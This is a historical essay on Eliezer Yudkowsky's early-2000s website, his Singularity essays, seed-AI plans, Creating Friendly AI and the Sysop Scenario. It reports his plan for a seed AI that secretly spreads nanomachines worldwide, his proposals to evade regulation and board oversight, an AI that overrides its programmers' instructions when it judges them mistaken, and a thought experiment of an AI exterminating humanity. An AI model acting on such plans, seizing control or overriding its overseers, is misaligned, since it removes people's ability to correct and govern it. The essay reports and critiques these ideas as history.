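# sysopmind.com: Eliezer Yudkowsky's personal website, about 2000 to 2004

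## What the website was and what it held

Sysopmind.com was the personal website of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, in the early 2000s. It held essays and question-and-answer pages on why people should want minds more intelligent than human ones, how to build them, and what might follow. Several of the essays were older than the site. Yudkowsky had begun publishing them in 1996, at seventeen, and had kept them at pobox.com/~sentience. He kept rewriting them after the move to sysopmind.com, and yudkowsky.net later replaced the site.

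In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The capitalized "Friendly" meant benevolent towards humans by design. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the wiki Timelines, dates the founding to 27 July. Yudkowsky became the Institute's research fellow. The Institute began accepting donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status, and changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

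Yudkowsky announced and defended his essays on mailing lists. The Extropians list, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) called "hugely active" in *The Extropian Creed*, belonged to a libertarian-leaning branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology. SL4, which carried its first message on 6 February 2000, had a narrower focus on superintelligence, transhumanism and threats to human survival. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky had devised for ideas about the future. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that the scale measures what a person can take in stride, not what the person has heard of.

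In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky defined the Singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He took the word from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who used it for the point where extrapolation fails because nobody can foresee what a greater mind will do. Other people used it to mean the pace of technical progress. Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, written for much the same circle, first explains the Singularity as the time when technology progresses infinitely fast, and only then brings in AI. Yudkowsky later wrote on yudkowsky.net that the word had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began, and that his kind of Singularity had little to do with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power.

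The means of getting there was to be a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Each new version is better at redesigning and so makes a better successor, until the series passes the human level. Nobody had built one. Yudkowsky thought the closest existing example was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in game-playing and chip design. But he pointed out in *Singularity Analysis* (1998) that Eurisko could not program new domains for itself.

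### Dates and addresses

Sysopmind.com most likely opened between 1 January and 11 October 2000. On the first date, Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians list and two others. His message, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), has only pobox.com addresses for the essay and for the home page in his signature. The earliest known link to the new domain is in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0* (Yudkowsky, 2000), sent on 11 October. A subscriber had praised an older version of the Extropian Principles, the movement's statement of its beliefs, and Yudkowsky asked what she thought of his own principles, at sysopmind.com/sing/principles.html. The site could be a little older if he already had the domain in January but was not yet giving it out.

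The latest known links to sysopmind.com are from January 2002. On the 23rd, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The Quest for the Purpose of Life*, sent a questioner to sysopmind.com/tmol-faq/meaningoflife.html, and on the 25th he gave the address again in a second reply under the same title (2002). The same FAQ was later at yudkowsky.net/tmol-faq, but the date of the move is unknown, and 2004 is an estimate of when sysopmind.com ended. The essays were still online in October 2005, when the blogger Laurel Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted the opening of one and sent her readers to "Yudkowsky's site" for the rest.

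The site also had a title, "The Low Beyond". Worley's FAQ recommends it by that name for "more details than you can shake a stick at", and the title appears on a copy of Yudkowsky's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) that a robotics blog posted in September 2002. The title is probably older than the domain, since the home page in Yudkowsky's January 2000 signature already had the file name beyond.html. It comes from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where the Low Beyond is one of the galaxy's zones.

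The name "sysopmind" looks very much like a reference to the mind of the Sysop in Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, though this is an inference from the word and the timing, without an explanation from Yudkowsky himself. A sysop, or system operator, runs a shared computer system, and Yudkowsky used the word for a superintelligence that would run the physical world in a comparable way. He was arguing about the scenario on the Extropians list in September 2000, a few weeks before the first known link. One subscriber complained of endless messages about "how wonderful the sysop will be", and Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* that he was getting sick of the man's attitude.

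### The pages

Two pages were on sysopmind.com beyond reasonable doubt, because Yudkowsky himself linked to them there. One is *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which he wrote to settle the meaning of "Singularitarian". The word had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky reserved it for someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". Four of the principles define the term. Under one of them, Ultratechnology, the Singularity has to come about by natural, technological means, so anyone who expects it to fulfil a prophecy should keep the prophecy out of the engineering. Another, Globalism, excludes anyone who wants a private Singularity, for instance by becoming the first uploaded human mind and leaving everyone else behind. Five further principles describe what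 Singularitarians tend to believe, and a person could reject any of those and still be a Singularitarian.

The Meaning of Life FAQ is the other, and Yudkowsky wrote it for readers without a technical background. Some of them found it by accident. *Compliments and Otherwise* (2000), a list message from that May, quotes a writer who asked the search engine Ask Jeeves about the meaning of life and got the FAQ as the answer. By January 2002 Yudkowsky was calling it "substantially outdated", though he still thought it a good place to start.

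The evidence that the site held the other essays is circumstantial. Yudkowsky revised *The Plan to Singularity* on 25 April 2001, six days after the *Principles*, when sysopmind.com was in use, so the *Plan* was very probably there as well. He had announced "Staring into the Singularity", his oldest essay on the subject, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), together with a page on enhancing human intelligence. The link-sharing site Upcarta lists an Internet Archive copy of a late version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001).

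The evidence for the page on future shock levels is weaker still. The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with nanotechnology, recommended the scale in an undated note, *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*. It added that you have probably found your own level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones look flaky. *Singularity Fun Theory*, now on yudkowsky.net, is dated 25 January 2002, which happens to be the day of the last known link to the old domain. It is uncertain where Yudkowsky first posted it.

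| Page | Content | First date | Last known revision | On sysopmind.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staring into the Singularity | Humans cannot comprehend minds smarter than their own, and should create them soon | 18 November 1996 | Version 1.2.5, listed under 27 May 2001 | Probable |
| Singularity Analysis | Replies to sceptics in a debate about Vinge's idea | 1998 | Unknown | Unconfirmed |
| Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life | Purpose and the human future, for nontechnical readers | 1999 | 2000 | Linked in January 2002 |
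| The Plan to Singularity | Technology, organisation and money needed for a seed AI | 1 January 2000 | Version 1.0.10, 25 April 2001 | Probable |
| The Singularitarian Principles | Who counts as a Singularitarian | 1 January 2000 | Version 1.0.2, 19 April 2001 | Linked in October 2000 |
| Future shock levels | A scale of how much change a reader can accept calmly | Unknown | Unknown | Unconfirmed |
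| Singularity Fun Theory | Whether intelligent beings could run out of fun | 25 January 2002 | Unknown | Unconfirmed |

### The Institute's own site

From the autumn of 2000 Yudkowsky was writing for two sites. The Internet Archive first captured singinst.org, the Institute's site, on 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the Institute was founded. Yudkowsky's message of 11 October gives sysopmind.com in the text as the address for his principles and singinst.org in the signature, under his job title.

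The technical papers went on the Institute's site. *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design for a seed AI, dates from 1998, so it must have started out on his personal pages. According to Timelines, he rushed out a second version for a Foresight gathering in May 2000 and released version 2.2.0 on 7 September, by which time the Institute existed. *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, about as long as a short book, followed in May 2001. *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to give such a system benevolent goals, reached version 0.9 on 18 April 2001 and version 1.0 on 15 June, a day after a shorter set of guidelines on the same subject. The Institute's site also held *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a paper for a volume that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. The advocacy and the material for general readers stayed on the personal site.

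The two were not strictly separate. The page for Yudkowsky's Singularitarian mailing list was on the Institute's site, with a notice that it "should be considered as being controlled by the individual Eliezer Yudkowsky". Projects also moved from the essays to the Institute. The *Plan* had proposed a new programming language, Flare, as an early step towards AI. The Institute announced in July 2001 that it had started developing Flare, acquired the domain flare.org for it in December, and cancelled the project in 2003.

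Yudkowsky marked large parts of the *Plan* obsolete on 1 September 2000, once the institute it had called for existed. The original scheme relied on open-source programmers and a new AI industry to do most of the work. In an added note, he wrote that the Institute had no current plans to develop by an open-source method, that the industry might prove unnecessary, and that a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He kept the older scheme online as a fallback.

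On 1 October 2002 the Institute moved to a new internet provider and put up a large amount of new text. *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists an FAQ, an appeal for small donations, twelve short introductory articles, and two pages headed "What is the Singularity?" and "Why Work Toward the Singularity". The last two replaced "An Introduction to the Singularity", which Yudkowsky now considered outdated and took offline. This is awkward for readers of the *Plan*, which assumes they already know why a Singularity is desirable and sends those who don't to a page with the same title.

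### How far the surviving texts can be trusted

An Internet Archive capture is good evidence of what was at an address on a particular day, but the page may have first appeared months earlier. Catalogue entries for captures are weaker evidence. For example, Upcarta lists 27 May 2001 for version 1.2.5 of "Staring into the Singularity", which could be the date of the revision or the capture.

Messages to the lists are useful evidence because Yudkowsky could not revise them later. The announcement of November 1996 shows that "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" was in "Staring into the Singularity" from the start. The announcement of the *Plan* reproduces the full table of contents as of 1 January 2000, with the size of every section (the longest, at 28K, is on what to do if nanotechnology comes first), and gives 2010 as the target date. The surviving copy of the *Plan* also has 2010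 but gives 2005 as preferable. The 2010 date is therefore original, but Yudkowsky may have added the preference for 2005 in one of ten small revisions.

The list archives also have gaps and errors. The Extropians list was at first open only to paying members, and nobody archived its early days. Yudkowsky learned this, to his horror, from another subscriber in *Re: Nextropians* (1999). Even documents written at the time can have wrong dates. *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), sent that April, gives the Singularitarian list's start date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", and Timelines repeats it. But 11 March 1999 was a Thursday and 11 April was a Sunday, so the month is probably wrong.

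Most of the long essays now survive as copies on other people's sites. *Singularity Analysis* carries a notice that lets anyone mirror it if they keep the text complete and link to the original. The *Plan* and the *Principles* say "All rights reserved", so people copied those two without a licence. A copy is fairly good evidence of the revision whose date it bears, but it can badly mislead readers about earlier versions. For example, later versions of "Staring into the Singularity" mention the Singularity Institute, which has puzzled readers who took them for the 1996 essay, written four years before the Institute existed.

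The date of the *Principles* is the hardest to establish, because the copy has 1 January 2000 at its head and 19 April 2001 just below. In one passage, Yudkowsky hopes that things "will be picking up shortly" with the creation of the Singularity Institute, which sounds as if he wrote it the winter before the founding. In another, he says that matters have become more complicated "with the invention of Friendly AI". He had remarked in October 2000 that the page needed revision, and he revised it the day after he released the first public version of *Creating Friendly AI*. The passages on Friendliness are therefore far more likely to date from April 2001 than from 1 January 2000.

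## The first position: create greater-than-human intelligence as fast as possible

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky traced his interest in the Singularity to a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. He recalled opening it at page 47 and reading that history would reach a place where extrapolation breaks down. His first thought was "Yes, he's right", and his second was that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published "Staring into the Singularity". In the announcement, he called its advice to get to the Singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning Of Life", presumably because only a greater mind could find the final one. That goal was his whole programme for about four years, though he has since called everything he wrote up to 2002 "completely obsolete".

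### The doubling argument

The essay opens with three versions of one sentence: computing speed doubles every two years, every two years of work, and every two *subjective* years of work. Papworth quoted all three on her blog. The last version matters once programs do the work, because a program on a computer twice as fast does two years of thinking in one.

Suppose that AIs reach the level of human researchers and take over the design of computers. Their first doubling of speed takes 24 months. They then run on the faster machines, so the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after that 6, then 3, and so on. The intervals add up to a finite time:

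24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + ... = 24 / (1 − ½) = 48 months

After five doublings, 46.5 months have passed and computers are 32 times faster. The remaining doublings, infinitely many, would have to fit into the last six weeks. Physical limits would eventually stop the series, but it could go a very long way first. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985. Yudkowsky's version is short enough to repeat in conversation, and the *Plan* recommended its key question, what happens when AIs are doing the research, to other writers who needed a fast dose of future shock.

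The argument assumes that only thinking takes time and that each doubling needs the same amount of thinking. Either assumption could be wrong. If every new generation of chips also spends three months in a factory that doesn't speed up, no interval can be shorter than three months. Speed then keeps doubling at a fast but steady rate, and nothing special happens at month 48. If instead each doubling takes twice as much thought as the one before, the researchers' added speed only offsets the added thought, and every interval stays at 24 months.

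The historical trend may already include some of the feedback, since real chip designers were using better computers every year. Yudkowsky returned to this years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he imagined Intel's engineers having to work on computers from 1998. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to fall back to roughly the 1998 rate. That fits his original picture, in which people of constant speed do the work and their tools make only a modest difference, but it doesn't address the factories.

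### How a seed AI would take off

By 1998 Yudkowsky had largely shifted his argument from hardware to software. In *Singularity Analysis*, he assumed that a seed AI's hardware would stay roughly fixed in the short term, and asked how much it could improve by rewriting itself. He used three quantities: power (the available computing hardware), efficiency (how much intelligence the program gets out of that hardware), and intelligence (which lets the program improve its own efficiency).

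Whether this loop takes off depends on the size of each gain relative to the last. Say that one unit of added intelligence lets the program find improvements worth half a unit, which lead to a quarter, and so on. The gains add up to two units and the program stalls, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain produces another at least as large, the process sustains itself until something outside it runs out. He called the threshold the Transcend Point. (A shrinking series was good news in the doubling argument, where the terms were waiting times. Here the terms are gains, and shrinking means failure.)

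Yudkowsky expected the hardest bottleneck to come below human level, at the point where a program can speed up its own routines but doesn't understand its own architecture well enough to invent new ones. Eurisko had got stuck at roughly that point. His design in *Coding a Transhuman AI* was an attempt to get past it, and the *Plan* relies on that design throughout.

In this design, the AI's mind is made of "domdules", or domain modules, each giving it an understanding of one subject. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky says a domdule must represent the objects in its domain, notice simple facts about them (similarities, causes, sequences), understand how those facts bear on a purpose, and invent something that meets a goal. Other modules handle goals and causal reasoning in general, so skills the AI learns in one domain can carry over to another.

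The most important domdule is the one for source code, which Yudkowsky compared to the visual cortex. People have no "codic cortex", and he thought a human programmer was like a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI that perceived code directly could work on its own code. Its programmers would also explain to it, in a form it could manipulate, everything from the lowest-level instructions to the reasoning behind the whole design. He thought this would take an enormous amount of original work, and he dismissed the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough.

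The Extropian philosopher Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, then strengthened it by noting that all humans operate at pretty much the same level of intelligence. This may be a coincidence, or every mind may get stuck at that level, so it is a reasonable guess for where AIs will stop.

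He answered that a process directed by genes, rather than people themselves, wires human brains. That process is far less intelligent than a person, so the human plateau is little evidence about a mind that can redesign itself. He also thought "human-equivalent" was misleading, because an AI with every human ability would still do routine calculation at a computer's speed, like a Kasparov who could examine a million chess moves in a fraction of a second. If the hardware were barely sufficient, the AI might stay at the human level for a while, but for ten years at most.

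I think the reply refutes the inference from human brains but leaves open whether some other plateau lies ahead. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He wrote several times in the same pages that More could be right, and he called his own claim that architecture was the last bottleneck "just a guess".

### The race against nanotechnology

The *Plan* argues for hurrying because of the danger from molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, which the engineer Eric Drexler had popularised in the 1980s. Yudkowsky expected governments and other organisations to develop its military uses as fast as they could and to use them immediately for blackmail or attack. He thought the Cold War had never become open war because nuclear weapons had built-in limitations, which nanoweapons lacked. He thought most of the Earth's population would probably be casualties, and he saw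 a significant chance that nobody would survive.

He judged plans by what he called navigation. For each possible action, one estimates the probability of each future, multiplies it by how good that future would be, and adds up the results. In his illustration, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with 50%, while another leads to war with 20% and to the Singularity with 45%. He didn't say which to choose. If all other futures count as zero, the second action is better whenever the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. Yudkowsky admitted that he never did such sums. He concluded from the method that only the *change* in a probability matters, so it makes sense to work on whichever probability one can change most.

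To find out what he could change, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort and none of the others came first.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate in the *Plan* |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains altered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices linking brains and computers to raise intelligence | 2020 |
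| People with brains altered in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading in general use | 2060 |

The nanotechnology date started from a forecast of 2015 that Drexler had given *Wired* in 1995. Yudkowsky first put the even-odds point at 2012, then moved it forward after a run of laboratory results and investments. AI was therefore about ten years behind in a race it had to win. He thought it could catch up, because money and programmers can speed up software more easily than almost anything else on the list. That gave the target of 2010. The preference for 2005 came from his worry that nanotechnology might be only five years away. (Neither technology arrived by either date.)

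The weak point in the argument is the war, which sets the deadline that motivates nearly every other choice in the document. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it difficult to visualise "the specific descent into chaos", and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would last.

Some transhumanists preferred uploading, the transfer of a human mind into a computer, to AI. They thought a superintelligence that had started out human might be kinder than one that had started out as a program. Yudkowsky doubted that a mind's origins would matter once it had grown, but replied that even if they did, sabotaging AI research to help uploading would be irrational. The fighting would reduce the chance of both kinds of Singularity and make nanotechnological war more likely. He also argued that uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and that nobody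 could close the gap.

This argument works well against sabotage, but much less well against someone who wants AI researchers to go slower and take more care. It also depends entirely on the dates in the table. If nanotechnology doesn't arrive until 2050, uploading becomes a contender again.

Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. In that case, the priority would be to move part of humanity to safety in self-sustaining space stations, and he wanted people to start designing them in advance. He thought the most effective preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI that would make up for its stupidity with the enormous computing power nanotechnology would provide. Failing that, people might use nanodevices to enhance a human brain until its owner could write the AI. He thought a nuclear war would set humanity back ten to fifty years without wiping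 it out. In case one happened, he proposed leaving a record of AI research somewhere likely to survive, such as Australia, to give AI a better chance the second time.

### The route to 2010

Yudkowsky wrote in the *Plan* that a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. So he wanted other people to do most of the work, as they had for the Web. Volunteers would develop the core AI architecture, Aicore, as open-source software, and businesses would build on it for profit.

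Yudkowsky planned to get the money from programming tools. He thought the attempt to replace human experts had been AI's great failed promise, and he preferred what he called mundane AI, which would work behind the scenes to find bugs and shorten projects. By his figure, information technology accounted for half of American capital spending, so even a modest saving would be worth a lot. The work was also the right kind of practice, because an AI that understands other people's programs is on its way to understanding its own.

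The technical timeline has fourteen stages, which alternate between Aicore and Flare, the programming language. Flare would store programs in a format that was easy to annotate, so an AI could attach notes about what each part was for. The first Aicore would be "crystalline", meaning humans wrote its parts by hand and it could not alter its own design. Later versions would share what they learned through a worldwide pool. The turning point is the ninth stage, a self-optimising compiler that can translate any program into Flare and back into fast machine code. From then on, the AI could read all of its own code. Programmers would gradually replace the hand-made parts with ones the AI could revise, and the last version would be Elisson, the full seed AI.

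Yudkowsky called his development times wild guesses. He hoped to release a first Flare within a year and to have an Aicore that "does something cool" in two or three, but he didn't expect many users for four years. That left six years for everything else if the target was 2010, or one year if it was 2005. He conceded that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was "a touch unrealistic".

Yudkowsky's cost estimates range from nothing to $1 billion, and he said that even their orders of magnitude were guesses. Three part-time volunteers could start slowly for free. About $100,000 would get one developer started on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore, but $300,000 should be available so the project could last three years. Around $10 million would pay for full development teams, writers and conventions. With $100 million to $1 billion, the Institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity",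 and might even beat the deadline. For comparison, he cited the Foresight Institute, which spent $404,000 in 1997.

In the plan's final stage, when Elisson showed signs of being able to surpass human intelligence, the Institute would quietly rent the best supercomputer it could get for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars. The resulting intelligence would need a small nanotechnology laboratory, which the Institute should have ready in its basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. The plan was meant to beat nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky expected the AI to develop it first, in full, within a couple of days. Tiny machines would then spread across the world in secret until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots.

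Yudkowsky's plan gave nobody outside the project a say. He wanted the Institute to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it by moving the work abroad or letting programmers contribute anonymously. He didn't trust the Institute's own board either. In his nightmare scenario, the directors lose their nerve at the last moment or start demanding "unworkable Asimov Laws", after the rules that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He thought the staff should be free to take the code and leave if the board interfered. He answered the question of who should decide how to program the final AI with "Well, me, of course", and then more impersonally with whoever knew the most about it. He thought these were engineering questions, and that a vote would only hand power to whoever chose the voters.

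Yudkowsky gave up the open-source method and the timeline within nine months. In the note at the head of the *Plan*, he attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, and referred readers to the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. If a seed AI needed fewer resources than he had thought, a private team could start work on one directly instead of first spending years building an industry to supply those resources.

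That solved the problem of speed, at least on paper, but it also removed a safeguard against self-deception. Under the old scheme, paying customers would have found out early whether Aicore was any good, whereas with the private team almost everything depended on the theory being right. Yudkowsky had warned in the *Plan* against becoming "just another AI project with one or two researchers", and had wanted Flare partly so that the Institute would have some successes along the way.

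### The case against delay

Yudkowsky rejected slowing down nanotechnology, the obvious response to its dangers, in *The Singularitarian Principles*. The surviving version is the revision of April 2001.

Yudkowsky had four reasons. The first was that bans in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists: "When ultratechnology is outlawed, only outlaws will have ultratechnology." He did support stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, as with nuclear weapons. Second, for everyone who wanted AI and feared nanotechnology, someone else felt the reverse, and if they all tried to suppress each other's work, less thoughtful people would end up in charge. Third, he worried that fear would spread, so a law against nanotechnology would soon become a law against AI. Finally, he didn't trust his own judgement that far, since AI might need hardware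 that only nanotechnology could provide.

Yudkowsky also objected to delay because about 150,000 people die every day, and he believed a Singularity could stop those deaths. His four grandparents were all alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. He argued that if humanity waited a generation, many people would die of old age and their descendants would face the same choice, since sooner or later someone would build either a superweapon or a superintelligence. He preferred that the superintelligence come first, because "at least intelligence can have conscience".

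The figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 55 million a year, or roughly 0.9% of the six billion people then alive. A year's delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Counting future generations would make the case for waiting much stronger. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone could use the extra year to make the outcome safer. Yudkowsky argued here that delay "would not alter the fundamental options", and that the coercion it required would probably make things worse by driving research into secrecy.

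He went further, writing that even if we knew any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, himself included, this "Shiva-Singularity" "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". The name apparently refers to the Hindu god of destruction. He thought being killed while bringing a superior mind into existence would be "significantly less pointless than dying of old age or nanowar". He didn't predict this outcome, and he much preferred Apotheosis, his name for a future of endless growth for every human being. But he was willing to say that human extinction could be acceptable if it produced a superior mind, which makes sense only if that mind would be worth more than the people it replaced.

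### Why a greater mind would be a better one

All of this rested on the premise that greater intelligence brings better morality. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky recalled once being sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical. As of April 2001, he still thought this "probably true", but no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to humans.

His best argument for the premise was historical. A Neanderthal could not have followed a modern debate about ethics, and would have got the answer wrong because nobody had yet thought of the necessary arguments. Yudkowsky said the same was true of himself as he had been five years before. He saw no reason to think that this progress had just ended, and believed there were at least as many fundamental arguments left to discover as he had already found. Anyone who argues against this is relying on intelligence to settle a moral question,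 which is the point at issue. This is what he meant by "intelligence is the essence of morality". On this view, if our species is too young to know what is ultimately right, the sensible thing is to create a mind that can find out.

It is a good argument for humility. People do correct their moral views by thinking harder, and it would be odd if the current generation were the first to have nothing left to learn. But the minds in all the examples already wanted to know what was right, and changed their opinions when they saw a better reason. A mind could be extremely good at working out what is true, including what humans would call right on reflection, and have no inclination to act on it. The argument supports building a superintelligence as fast as possible only if greater intelligence brings with it the desire to know and do what is right, and the comparison with Neanderthals doesn't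 show that it does.

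## The second position: benevolence has to be designed

By April 2001 Yudkowsky no longer expected a superintelligence to turn out kind on its own. He revised *The Singularitarian Principles* that month but kept much of the older argument, so the text contains both views. Under the heading "Apotheosis", he doubted that superhuman ethics would necessarily look like kindness. He added that Friendly AI complicated the question, presumably because programmers might be able to decide the answer in advance.

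The passage headed "Globalism" combines two claims in a similar way. Yudkowsky argued there that the Singularity would affect everyone alike, because the forces involved were too large for differences between people to matter, "like a tidal wave washing across a pond". He added that under "volition-based Friendliness" the same force might respect individual choices, and that if it respected anyone's, it would respect those of all sentient minds. That respect would depend on the design, not on the size of the forces.

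### *Creating Friendly AI*

Eight weeks later the Institute published the design. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendliness as behavior that benefits humans and doesn't harm them. The definition covers any AI able to make plans in the real world, however far it surpasses humans. He therefore ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI is stupid or believes something false, and he assumed that nobody could restrain it by force.

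Yudkowsky began with motives, because most stories about AI concern slaves who rebel or allies who betray. He traced such stories to human social instincts. A person who is hit gets angry because evolution favoured ancestors who hit back. An AI has no such history, so it would retaliate only if someone had built it to or if it concluded that retaliation served one of its goals. He had made the same point about possessiveness on the Extropians list in March 2000, writing that humans, unlike seed AIs, have "whole symphonies of emotional tones" attached to the idea of ownership.

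This is a good reason not to expect resentment or a lust for power, but it doesn't make an AI safe, since even an AI without selfishness could need the atoms people are made of. *Creating Friendly AI* discusses such a case, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity. Yudkowsky replied that the story shocks people because they all recognise the action as unfriendly. He argued that an AI that fully understood what in their minds makes that judgement might avoid the disaster without any compromise in its design. The AI would also have to act on that understanding, and the goal system was supposed to ensure that it did.

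The goal system has one supergoal, Friendliness, which is the only thing the AI wants for its own sake. Everything else is a subgoal, which the AI wants only as far as it predicts that the subgoal will lead to Friendliness. Suppose it wants more computers so that it can find cures for diseases. If it learns that taking them would shut down a hospital, it no longer predicts that taking them will lead to Friendliness, so it stops wanting to. The same applies to curiosity, self-improvement and the AI's own survival, all of which humans tend to want for their own sake.

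The next problem is how to tell the AI what Friendliness is. If the programmers write a definition and the AI simply pursues it, a mistake in the definition is very hard to fix, because the AI judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has, and almost any change looks bad by that standard. Yudkowsky's solution, "external reference semantics", was to have the AI treat its definition as a hypothesis about something outside itself. The AI would treat what the programmers say as evidence about that thing, much like a reading from an instrument, and would recognize that the evidence can be wrong.

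Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary planet where Dexters and Sinisters fight bitterly over whether to drive on the right or the left. Both groups value human life and want fewer accidents, and they disagree only about which side of the road is safer. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side had fewer accidents.

Suppose that all the programmers are Dexters and tell the AI that driving on the right is Friendly. If it adopts this as its supergoal, it will keep cars on the right whatever it learns later. If it treats the statement as evidence, it can work out that the programmers want to save lives and believe the right is safer. Say, for illustration, that their statement makes it 90% confident that the right is safer, which is odds of 9 to 1. It then sees accident records that would be 99 times as likely if the left were safer. The odds become 9 to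 99, its confidence drops to about 8%, and it moves the traffic to the left, disobeying the instruction but doing what the programmers wanted.

The Dexters' mistake was about a fact, but programmers can also have bad values. Yudkowsky observed that people choose between moralities by standards such as consistency, lack of obvious bias, and symmetry between observers. An AI could learn those standards from its programmers and apply them to the programmers' own conclusions. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if every programmer were wrong about what that was, and it would redesign itself accordingly if someone later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*. He presented this as an ideal, but he required a real Friendly AI to be sensitive to its programmers' intentions, including any intention that it become independent of them.

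The programmers still have to get some things right. If their sense of what counts as bias is itself biased, the AI will learn that fault along with the method of checking for faults. The AI must also begin by treating their statements as evidence, or it will have no reason to correct anything. In September 2000 Yudkowsky had written that one doesn't do "research" in this area, because one "gets it right the first time". His next sentence said that the AI could be trusted to recover from its programmers' mistakes. These claims are consistent if the capacity to recover is what has to be right the first time. That is a much weaker requirement than a flawless moral code, but nobody had shown how to test for it.

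### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky was predicting what a Friendly superintelligence would do well before he published the design. In the March 2000 exchange, he considered a thousand people who each want to become a "Power", Vinge's word for a godlike mind. If they fight, each has a 0.1% chance of winning. He thought a "trusted Sysop Mind" that protected everybody might have only a 30% chance of working, but that was 300 times better. Running away wouldn't help, since "Andromeda wouldn't be far enough", and neither would the threat of mutual destruction.

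The 30% was a guess, but the argument would also work with 1%, which is still ten times better than 0.1%. It depends on the other options being hopeless, and Yudkowsky mostly asserted that they were.

By March 2001 he was describing the Sysop as something like a computer's operating system. Each person would own a share of "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and control it through an interface the Sysop provided. An attempt to violate someone else's rights would return an error. A person could consent to almost anything on their own behalf. "Consent - volition - is everything", Yudkowsky wrote in that month's discussion.

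Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, objected that the Sysop would tell him what he couldn't do with computronium his own nanobots had built. He would rather live free at the risk of destruction than safe in a cage. Yudkowsky had already answered an earlier complaint about control by pointing out that nobody controls their own neurons or quarks. He held that "maintaining control" means using whatever tool is most likely to work. This is a fair reply to someone who wants control in order to be safe, but Worley wanted it for its own sake and had accepted the risk.

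The same day, Yudkowsky issued what he called his Standing Challenge. He asked critics to name a specific action that people ought to be free to take and that a Sysop would forbid, and he didn't accept general complaints about control.

Robert Bradbury proposed manufacturing a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of having consented. Yudkowsky thought this looked "blazingly evil" but couldn't rule out a loophole. One might be able to use a copy of a real woman who had come to accept such a fate freely and without false beliefs. Justin Corwin wanted to simulate minds of about human intelligence for a game theory experiment that would hurt most of them and erase them all. Yudkowsky told him to run it in less detail, so that the simulation never produced anyone with rights.

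Both men had named something concrete that a Sysop would probably prevent. Neither had won, because the example had to be something a person *should* be able to do, and a Sysop with correct moral judgement would allow anything a person should be able to do. A subscriber called Emlyn protested that nobody knew what a Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that the real issue was how far one expected the Sysop to decide such things correctly. That is a sensible description of the disagreement, but it means the challenge can't reassure anyone who doubts that the AI will be Friendly.

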